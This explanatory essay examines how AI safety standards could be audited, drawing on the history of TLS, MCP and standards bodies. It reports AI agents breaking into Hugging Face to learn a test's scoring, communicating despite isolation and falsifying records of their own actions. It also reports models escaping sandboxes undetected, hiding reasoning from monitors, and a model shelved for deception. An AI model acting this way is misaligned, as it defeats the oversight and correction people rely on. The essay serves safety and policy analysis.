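An incident lets investigators study behaviour with real consequences, which no planned test can do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then allowed two METR employees and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' records at its offices.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's first account, the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded from their written reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring system worked. Guarding the solutions more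 closely would therefore not have removed the main motive.

The incident also shows a limit of testing models only before release. METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks earlier, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most came from a model OpenAI was using internally.

No outsider could have reached these conclusions without OpenAI's records, which included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, partly because they pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI supplied more. There was still far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself calls "often-unreliable".

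In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the account of their own actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by the Redwood investigator, describes the cases the team saw as easy to notice. The team did not see any agent successfully alter the original source of the transcripts. Still, an investigator needs records that the agents under investigation cannot change, much as Certificate Transparency keeps a record that certificate authorities cannot secretly edit. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

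OpenAI decided what the team could investigate. Greenblatt lists several subjects outside the agreement, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the attackers got, and whether the planned fixes were good enough. An auditor would need to examine these subjects to decide whether OpenAI had met a security standard.

METR did not take payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for the analysis. It also admits that its team worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the problem makes them easier to trust. But an investigator with a legal right to see the records would have much less reason to worry about whether companies would invite outsiders again.

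A legal duty to report incidents, such as California's, has a similar weakness. If an incident harms nobody outside the company, outsiders may have no way to discover it. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. An auditor could then compare the logs with the reports a company files.

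### Auditing the company

An audit can establish facts that no test of a model can, such as who approved a release and whether they had seen the safety results, but only if the auditors have access to documents and staff. METR's work in 2026 shows how much that access varies.

| Work by METR | What its staff could see | The company's control |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning | Some redactions |
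| Hugging Face investigation, July to August | Transcripts, messages and staff at OpenAI | OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information |
| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | That report only | Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |

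METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. The pilot shows that competitors will sometimes accept the same outside assessor, which makes them easier to compare.

The review of Anthropic's risk report was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's own report, and call it "relatively lightweight" for that reason. Reviewers with only that report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't tell whether the company left out an awkward fact. Anthropic did not use its right to redact or veto the review.

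Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the closer arrangement with METR on 15 October. METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. The team can compare what Anthropic does with what it has promised, which makes the arrangement much closer to a real audit. Other companies may follow, because Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

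Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company should be able to see, or how they should report it. Until such standards exist, a favourable report on one company may rest on much less evidence than a critical report on another.

No one has settled who should pay for evaluation, either. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture could survive losing one client, but laboratories working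 under the Common Criteria also took money from the companies whose products they tested, with poor results.

Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better and says it is paying because neither exists yet. That is a reasonable way to start, since the alternative for now may be no evaluation at all, but it would be a bad permanent arrangement.

Evaluators with this much access also need strong security of their own. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The incentive to attack evaluators will grow as they learn more secrets from more companies.

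### Monitors and what they can see

A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that watches an AI agent and can block an action or alert a person. Of the methods considered here, monitoring comes closest to a browser refusing a connection, because it can prevent harm as well as record it. But the developer runs the monitor, so an outsider still has to check whether it works.

One way to check a developer's safeguards is to try to defeat them. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR reported in March 2026 that the test revealed several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR and Redwood Research reported in October, also revealed new weaknesses. These tests are useful because they give the company a specific list of things to fix. But finding nothing in three weeks would not have proved the monitoring reliable.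 Some flaws in TLS went undetected for years, even though far more people had the chance to find them.

Many monitors depend on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew partly on 25 expert interviews, warned that this kind of oversight could weaken as models improved. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

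凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the earlier models that AISI tested had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. As models do more of their work without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

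AISI also measured how often models could leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, without alerting a monitor that had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards for the test. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, but AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

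Another kind of monitor reads the model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly to explain fully how they work. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what it is doing.

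Anthropic already uses monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can support a suspicion or help explain an incident, but it would be premature for a standard to accept them as proof of safe behaviour. The proofs about TLS 1.3 started from an exact description of the protocol, and nobody has a comparable description of how a large AI model makes decisions.

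Outsiders would also need access to a model's internals to use such tools. Without it, they would have to rely on the developer's readings. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits, so an auditor would struggle to judge those readings from a written summary.

### Checking how chips are used

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in large data centres. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, so some researchers think they offer a better way to verify an agreement between governments that do not trust each other.

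*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A trustworthy chip could keep a signed record of its work, which an inspector could compare with what the owner had declared. The aim is to verify a specific claim without exposing everything else the data centre does.

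*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines another option, limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips training a large model together must constantly share results, but running a finished model requires much less communication between groups. Slow links could therefore make a very large training run impractical while still allowing ordinary use. The report describes this option as relatively promising, but limiting data exchange would not show whether the models already in use were safe.

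Verification of this kind is much harder than securing a TLS connection, where the two computers cooperate. With chips, the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user might all be helping a government deceive the inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that most of the resulting technical problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

Funding was also small. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and expected to provide another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the total is about $14 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend on evaluation over five years.

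Any estimate of how long the hardware would take depends heavily on assumptions about each stage of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with development and pilot projects, then having world-class experts attack the designs, and only then manufacturing them at scale. One suggestion is for NIST to organise the attacks as an international competition.

NIST's post-quantum competition took eight years to produce its first standards. A hardware competition on the same model might take about as long, and large-scale manufacturing would start only after that. It could go faster if intelligence agencies did the testing or the designs needed fewer rounds of changes. But shortening the testing would be risky because a fatal flaw can take years to surface, as it did in the post-quantum candidate SIKE.

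Manufacturing adds further delay. A security feature inside a chip protects only new chips, so the old ones would have to wear out, leave service or be inspected in some other way. Devices that attach to existing chips could avoid part of that wait. More money would help with some of this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that some of the research needs "substantial serial time", meaning that one step has to finish before the next can begin. Hiring more people therefore cannot speed up all of it.

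The methods that rely on people could start sooner because they need no new chips. Inspectors can interview staff, and governments can protect whistleblowers. But an agreement that depended only on these methods would be weakest in countries where speaking to an inspector is most dangerous.

### Which requirements can outsiders check now?

The table sorts some requirements that an AI safety standard might contain by how well an outsider could check them in December 2026.

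| Requirement | Checkable now? | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Access to the company's website |
| Assign responsibility for risk and keep records | Yes | Access to documents and staff |
| Test a model before release | Yes | The test records, and preferably a chance to repeat the tests |
| Report serious incidents | Partly | Complete logs that the company's agents cannot alter |
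| Run an effective monitor | Partly | Repeated attempts to defeat it, especially after a new model arrives |
| Withhold a model that has a specified dangerous ability | Partly | Tests that bring out the model's full abilities |
| Make sure a model behaves safely in real use | No | Research on test awareness and on models' internal activity |
| Keep training below an agreed limit, even if a government tries to cheat | No | Chip security or monitoring devices that have survived serious attack |

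Only the first of these can be checked without permission, as with a TLS scan. The other two that outsiders can check today depend on access, which a company can refuse or restrict. Legislators could change that without any scientific advance by giving qualified auditors a right to see records and deciding who pays the auditors. The same rules would help with incident reports, since a company would find it harder to leave out an event if an auditor could read its logs.

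A standard can still include the requirements in the last two rows, but it should not treat a certificate as proof that a developer has met them. For now, an auditor could check that the developer looked for unsafe behaviour, recorded what it found and acted on it.

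## Does competition hasten or delay secure standards?

Competition speeds up improvements that customers notice. It brought SSL to the web within months and led to a faster handshake in TLS 1.3. Security improved too, but mainly when it came with something companies already wanted, such as speed or access to a rival's market. Companies also have more reason to share a standard when their products must work together. AI developers need the tools their models use to be compatible, but not the models themselves.

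### Netscape against Microsoft

Netscape knew that digitally signed card transactions would protect payments better than SSL 2. The Columbia University slides call them, in a strong sense, the best possible answer. The signature could cover the items bought and would give the shop evidence to show a judge. But Netscape wasn't a bank, so it couldn't arrange for banks to link customers' certificates to their cards or for shops to get the new way of collecting payments they would have needed.

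Netscape, Microsoft, IBM, Visa and Mastercard tried to establish a joint standard for secure payments, called SET, but SSL beat it. Fox (2002), in *Internet TAO*, says this was because SSL was simple, Netscape led the market, other companies were free to implement the specification, and nobody wanted to wait for internet commerce.

SSL 2's quick design left gaps. In a mailing list message titled *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems*, Hallam-Baker (1996) complained that the designers had not considered attacks on integrity at all. Simon Spero had built a demonstration in which a user connected to one site and got another site's home page, while the browser still displayed the key symbol for a secure connection.

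Microsoft responded with PCT, a revision of SSL 2 that only Microsoft's own browser and server software supported. Hallam-Baker thought PCT closed a good number of SSL's holes, while Netscape's SSL 3 closed only a few. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The SSL 3.0 Protocol* says that PCT overcame some of SSL 2's shortcomings, but its *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol* says only that Microsoft claimed this. Appendix B adds that PCT annoyed the rest of the industry, which accused Microsoft of having no interest in working with standards bodies.

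Hallam-Baker believed Microsoft wanted to force Netscape to open up SSL, because otherwise Netscape could change the protocol whenever it liked and shut Microsoft out. If so, the plan worked. Netscape did not want Microsoft to take the lead, so it developed SSL 3, a much bigger change from SSL 2. The web now faced a split between two incompatible protocols.

Tim Dierks, who later edited the TLS 1.0 standard, has described how the companies avoided that split. He worked at Consensus Development and had written the reference implementation of SSL 3 under contract to Netscape. The firm hosted a meeting at which Barbara Fox represented Microsoft. Netscape and Microsoft agreed to support an open standard under the IETF.

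According to Dierks, the IETF had to make small changes to SSL 3, and renamed it, to avoid seeming to rubber-stamp Netscape's work. He thinks this looks silly in retrospect, but at least one of the changes was useful. O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities* notes that TLS adopted HMAC, a keyed check that shows whether anyone has altered a message.

The rivalry had fairly clear benefits. SSL 3 came out less than two years after SSL 2. Netscape would have had to fix SSL 2 anyway, but Microsoft's repaired version forced it to move quickly. The agreement also saved websites from supporting two protocols.

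The rush to release SSL 2 left it with flaws that a longer review might have caught. The truce then removed the pressure to improve its successors. Fox argues that Netscape gave up control of SSL as soon as it became an IETF standard, and that the company's lack of economic incentive "froze the protocol specification in 1996". TLS 1.1 did not appear until 2006, although researchers had warned about TLS 1.0's encryption in 2002.

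Fox worked for Netscape's main rival, and Netscape had other reasons to stop investing, since it was also losing the browser market to Microsoft at the time. Still, her explanation fits the long gap. A company that improves a shared standard pays for work that its competitors can use for free. Fox predicted in 2002 that a new company could take the lead on SSL at very little cost, but more than a decade passed before one did.

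### What did companies want from TLS 1.3?

Google's rival design of 2013 pushed the IETF to make TLS faster. A full handshake between browser and server takes two round trips in TLS 1.2 and one in TLS 1.3. On a mobile connection with 100-millisecond round trips, this saves a tenth of a second before a page starts to load. Large web companies care about such delays because impatient visitors leave. They also controlled enough browsers and servers to deploy the new version quickly.

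TLS 1.3 was both faster and safer, so its success does not show which of the two persuaded companies to adopt it. But companies could measure the gain in speed the same day, whereas forward secrecy helps only if somebody later steals a key. Because both came in one version, companies could not take the speed without the forward secrecy.

Standards designed around the needs of large companies may not suit other users. Gutmann says the designers of HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web pages, optimised it for large content providers. By his account, when a multinational organisation asked for a setting that would let others use HTTP/2 as a general carrier for data, the reply was "Let them eat HTTP/1". Gutmann is a harsh critic of the IETF, so others may remember the exchange differently.

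Banks had little use for TLS 1.3's faster page loads on their internal networks, and the protocol stopped them from decrypting their own recorded traffic to search it for fraud, intruders and faults. Hallam-Baker wrote in 1996 that banks and nuclear power stations had a legitimate need to inspect traffic on their own networks. RSA key transport had happened to meet that need.

In September 2016 BITS, the technology arm of an association of US financial firms, asked the IETF's TLS working group to keep RSA key transport in TLS 1.3. The group had dropped it about two years earlier and did not bring it back. Supporters of inspecting encrypted traffic, including companies that sell network-monitoring equipment, then proposed other ways to allow inspection in TLS 1.3. The group did not adopt those either.

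They got what they wanted from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a variant of TLS 1.3 called Enterprise TLS in October 2018, two months after the IETF published the original. The IETF objected to the name, and ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security in 2019.

In a normal key exchange, the server picks a new secret number b for each connection and sends g^b. Under the ETSI variant, it keeps the same b for a long time and gives a copy to the monitoring equipment. Anyone who has b can take the client's public value g^a from a recording, compute g^(ab) and decrypt the connection. The client needs no changes, so an ordinary browser can connect to such a server without detecting anything unusual.

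One argument for the variant is that many companies would probably have stayed on TLS 1.2 without it. Within a bank's own data centre, the harm is small because the bank owns both ends of the connection. The objection is stronger for public websites, where visitors would lose forward secrecy without knowing it. RFC 9846 now forbids servers from reusing key-exchange values, but a browser can't easily enforce this because it sees only one value per visit.

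The split did protect everyone else. In earlier versions, the IETF had kept weak options in the main standard for the people who needed them, and attackers eventually used those options against people who did not. This time, a company that wanted the weaker design had to choose it deliberately.

### A protocol for AI agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the closest AI equivalent to early SSL. It gives AI agents a common format for using outside tools, so developers do not need a separate connection for every pair of agent and tool. A tool's owner runs a small program, called a server, that offers the tool to agents.

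MCP's first year resembled the early history of SSL. IBM and Google released rival protocols in March and April 2025, though these mainly connected agents to each other. OpenAI began to support MCP in March, and in December Anthropic donated it to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others. Google's protocol joined the same foundation in August 2026. MCP passed from one company to a shared body in 13 months, while SSL took nearly two years to get from the release of SSL 2 to the first IETF draft.

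MCP spread much faster than the early internet. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after release. The internet needed roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because starting an MCP server is far easier than connecting a university to the internet in 1975. Still, MCP's designers had little time before thousands of people depended on their choices.

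The original release of MCP had no standard way for a server to check what an agent was allowed to do. The March 2025 version added an optional one, based on a widely used system called OAuth. It relied on a method for registering an agent's software with a server it had never connected to before. Many MCP server developers lacked the expertise to implement that method correctly.

Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, tested real servers that used authorisation and found a flaw in this registration method on 96.6% of them. Some of the flaws let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access. The figure excludes servers without authorisation, which may be even less secure or may offer nothing that needs protecting.

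In November 2025 MCP's maintainers switched to a different registration method, in which the client points to a document that describes the client. They kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would still work. This was MCP's first compatibility option, and it came within a year of release. SSL and TLS accumulated many such options, and some were still causing problems twenty years later.

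In April 2026, there was a dispute over who should be responsible for security. OX Security reported that when MCP starts a server on the user's computer, it runs whatever command the configuration contains without checking it. Anyone who could influence the configuration could therefore run their own code. The official development kits contain this behaviour, so software built on them inherits it. One proposed fix was to start only verified servers.

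Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol depends on users being able to trust their configuration, and each application's developers are responsible for ensuring that they can. This is reasonable, since plenty of ordinary software also runs the commands in its settings. The fix would also have broken how every existing server of this type starts.

The history of TLS still gives some reason for concern. The IETF left RSA key transport in place and told programmers how to hide its errors, and many programmers got this wrong for two decades. A protocol that leaves the same precaution to thousands of application developers is likely to have similar results. The fix will also get harder as more people build servers.

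Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, but they do not claim to have shown that one already exists, and they call for studies to find out. They also point out that nobody yet has a robust way to stop a malicious tool from misleading an AI agent, a problem that TLS did not have and that better authorisation would not solve.

#### Who controls MCP?

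Under MCP's rules, two lead maintainers serve for life and have the final say over its direction. Only they can propose changes to its governance. The foundation that now looks after MCP allows at most eight top-level members, each with a seat on its governing board. All eight are companies, and the list has not changed since the foundation launched. For its first three years, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block can each veto changes to the foundation's charter.

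The IETF fills many of its senior positions through a committee of ten randomly chosen participants, and a similar committee can remove leaders before their terms end. That system has weaknesses too. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis that found the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts in the 2010s.

Control by a few people could help security, because two maintainers can make authorisation compulsory much faster than a working group that has to answer every objection. But they could also refuse a security measure that would cost their employers money, and nobody could remove them. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse the maintainers of doing this. The usual remedy for a badly run open project is to copy it and start again, but that would be difficult here because the companies most able to support a rival already belong to the foundation.

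### Pressure to release AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models compete mostly on the models themselves, and releasing a better one first brings in customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two more models a few weeks later. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes this pace as "breakneck speed".

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

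People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at completing tasks without human help, and its fault was closely related to this selling point. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A customer who tries such a model for an afternoon will notice that it is persistent well before noticing that it deceives.

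OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can hold back a product under heavy competition, even when no outside standard requires it. But this is a single case, and the decision was easier than it might seem. OpenAI already had three new models on sale, so cancelling the fourth did not leave customers without a recent product. It had also just been through the Hugging Face break-in, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in led OpenAI to pause its training.

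In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs two more months of safety work. If both wait, neither loses ground. But each knows that if it waits alone, the other will take its customers, so both may release early, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

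In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was open about the pressure a company faces, but the clause also means that the least careful developer could influence the standard that the others follow.

By mid-2026, many people at these companies wanted someone outside them to change the terms of competition. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support".

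OpenAI followed this with a more specific proposal. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards work before they build models beyond agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. But the proposal doesn't specify the limits or what counts as passing, and companies are most likely to disagree on those details.

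### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies that want common rules may still prefer mild ones. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

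Under the bill, outside evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics had three main complaints:

- **Evaluators.** Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.
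- **Blocking.** The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- **Updates.** The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. With some state laws overridden, any stricter rule would have to come from Congress.

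The complaint about evaluators has the best historical support, because manufacturers sought out lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria. Licensing alone might not prevent this, because someone would have to be willing to revoke licences.

The complaint about updates is especially awkward for Anthropic. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, and a law that only Congress could strengthen would have that problem.

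Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put some of the company's existing proposals into legal language because lawmakers had asked to see it, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended a meaningful test in court as protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power. He wrote that the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

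Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI could be impossible to undo. He suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first.

That may be right, but the draft is weak evidence that competition with other developers was the reason. Its limits on blocking would protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Hashim suggests instead that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from federal officials because the government had already targeted it. He also acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security. The FRONTIER Act would also override many of the same state laws.

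### When does a company gain from a shared standard?

The table compares the commercial reasons for joining a shared standard with the reasons for staying outside it.

| Who | Reason to share | Reason to stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1996 | Secure connections to sites and browsers that used Netscape's protocol | Full control over PCT |
| Google, from 2013 | Faster connections between many companies' browsers and servers | A head start with its own design |
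| Banks, 2018 | Newer encryption that still works with ordinary browsers | The ability to decrypt recorded traffic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Access to tools already built for MCP | Control over its own format |
| Developers of the most capable models, 2026 | Rivals bear the same costs of testing | Earlier releases while rivals wait |

In most of these cases, companies shared a standard because their products were worth more when they worked with other companies' products. This is a strong incentive to connect products, but not to make the connections secure. Companies adopted MCP to reach more tools, and would have had nearly the same reason to adopt it even if it had no authorisation.

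A company gains from avoiding a standard when others can still connect to it and the harm falls on someone else. If a public website used the ETSI variant, for example, every browser could still connect, and only the visitors would lose protection.

AI developers lack the main incentive that companies had to share security protocols, because a model works just as well for its customers if a rival's model has never had a safety test. The commercial benefit of a common testing rule is that competitors face the same delay and expense. A developer that already tests thoroughly gains most from such a rule, because the rule adds little to its own costs. That is a reason to check what the developer's proposals leave out, though it doesn't make them wrong.

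That benefit also disappears if rivals can cheat without anyone noticing. When the browser makers agreed to remove old versions of TLS together, each could download the others' browsers to check that they had. An AI developer has no similar way to check whether a competitor ran its tests properly. Auditors with access to every company's records would therefore help developers as well as regulators, because a company could wait without falling behind if it knew that its rivals were waiting too.

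## What timelines does this history suggest for AI safety standards?

If a committee began a technical standard for AI safety in December 2026 and took as long as past committees did on TLS and post-quantum encryption, the standard would come out between 2029 and 2034. Several people who follow AI closely expect AI to match the best human experts before then. The range of dates for the standard illustrates past speeds and is not a prediction. It is based on a handful of cases, and AI differs from internet protocols in ways that could make the work much faster or much slower.

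### Forecasting from past projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the project would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar projects, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

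*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) uses this story to explain reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The forecaster collects similar past projects (the reference class), works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Kahneman called this the outside view. The team's first guesses came from the inside view, in which people think through the details of their own plan and are usually too optimistic.

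The UK government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Cost forecasts for rail projects had been wrong by an average of 44.7%, and seventy years of data showed no improvement in transport cost forecasts. Flyvbjerg blames both optimism and planners who deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved.

A forecast like this would have helped with the EU's AI standards, whose first deadline allowed less than a third of the average time.

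The history of TLS can't support forecasts as good as those for railways. Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, and he concedes that one is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as "both art and science". A dozen or so security standards are too few to give a reliable distribution, and none of them covers anything like an AI model.

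### Who picks the reference class?

People can often get the answer they want by choosing a convenient reference class. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of estimating how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. North Korean men live to 68 on average, his brother died at 46, and his grandfather died at 82. A forecaster might prefer to use dictators of small countries with nuclear weapons, but there are very few.

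Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for a single case. The arrival of AI safety standards is close to a single case.

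The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has applied the objection to forecasts about AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he wrote that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer should be. In a later post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson had compared advanced AI with the arrival of farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well compare it with the origin of life, and another blogger had put it in the same class as failed prophecies of a new world. Nobody could tell in advance which comparison was right.

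Yudkowsky accepts the method when the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. He cites an experiment in which people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, but on average finished only three days before. They would have predicted better by asking when they had finished last time. But a test of whether an AI model behaves honestly differs from an encryption protocol far more than a person's Christmas shopping differs from one year to the next.

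People can justify very different timelines for AI safety standards by choosing different precedents. An optimist can cite SSL 2, which Netscape designed and built in three months. Counting from December 2026, that would mean March 2027. A pessimist can cite the US electricity industry, which got enforceable reliability rules forty years after a huge blackout, and that would mean 2066.

Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, thought Yudkowsky's requirement was too strict. He argued that people nearly always treat an important problem as unique, and that even a rough comparison with past cases usually beats their detailed reasoning. *Multitudinous outside views* makes another common reply, which is to consult several reference classes instead of looking for the right one. The forecaster must still decide how much weight to give each class. One reader of the post offered $100 to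 anyone who could solve that problem by the end of the following year, but had little hope that anyone would.

Hanson's reply is a good argument against a committee that promises a finished standard next year but can't name another committee that finished one that quickly. It doesn't justify trusting a predicted date to be accurate to within a few years. That would require knowing why each past case took as long as it did and whether the same causes apply to AI.

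### What past speeds would mean in dates

The table does nothing more than add the time each past case took to December 2026.

| Past case | Time taken | Same time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL 2 | 3 months | March 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 10 months | October 2027 |
| TLS 1.0 | 2 years 2 months | February 2029 |
| EU standard on quality management for AI | 3 years 1 month | January 2030 |
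| TLS 1.3 | 4 years 4 months | April 2031 |
| TLS 1.3, revised text | 5 years 11 months | November 2032 |
| Average European standard | 6 years | December 2032 |
| First post-quantum standards | About 8 years | Around late 2034 |

TLS 1.3 accounted for about a fifth of connections 15 months after publication. An AI standard that followed the same schedule would account for a fifth of use in July 2032. At the pace of post-quantum cryptography, it would account for half of use in about spring 2036.

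For AI, "a fifth of use" could mean a fifth of developers, of models or of conversations, and these might give very different dates. If one company handled a fifth of all conversations and adopted the standard overnight, the share of conversations covered would jump from zero to a fifth.

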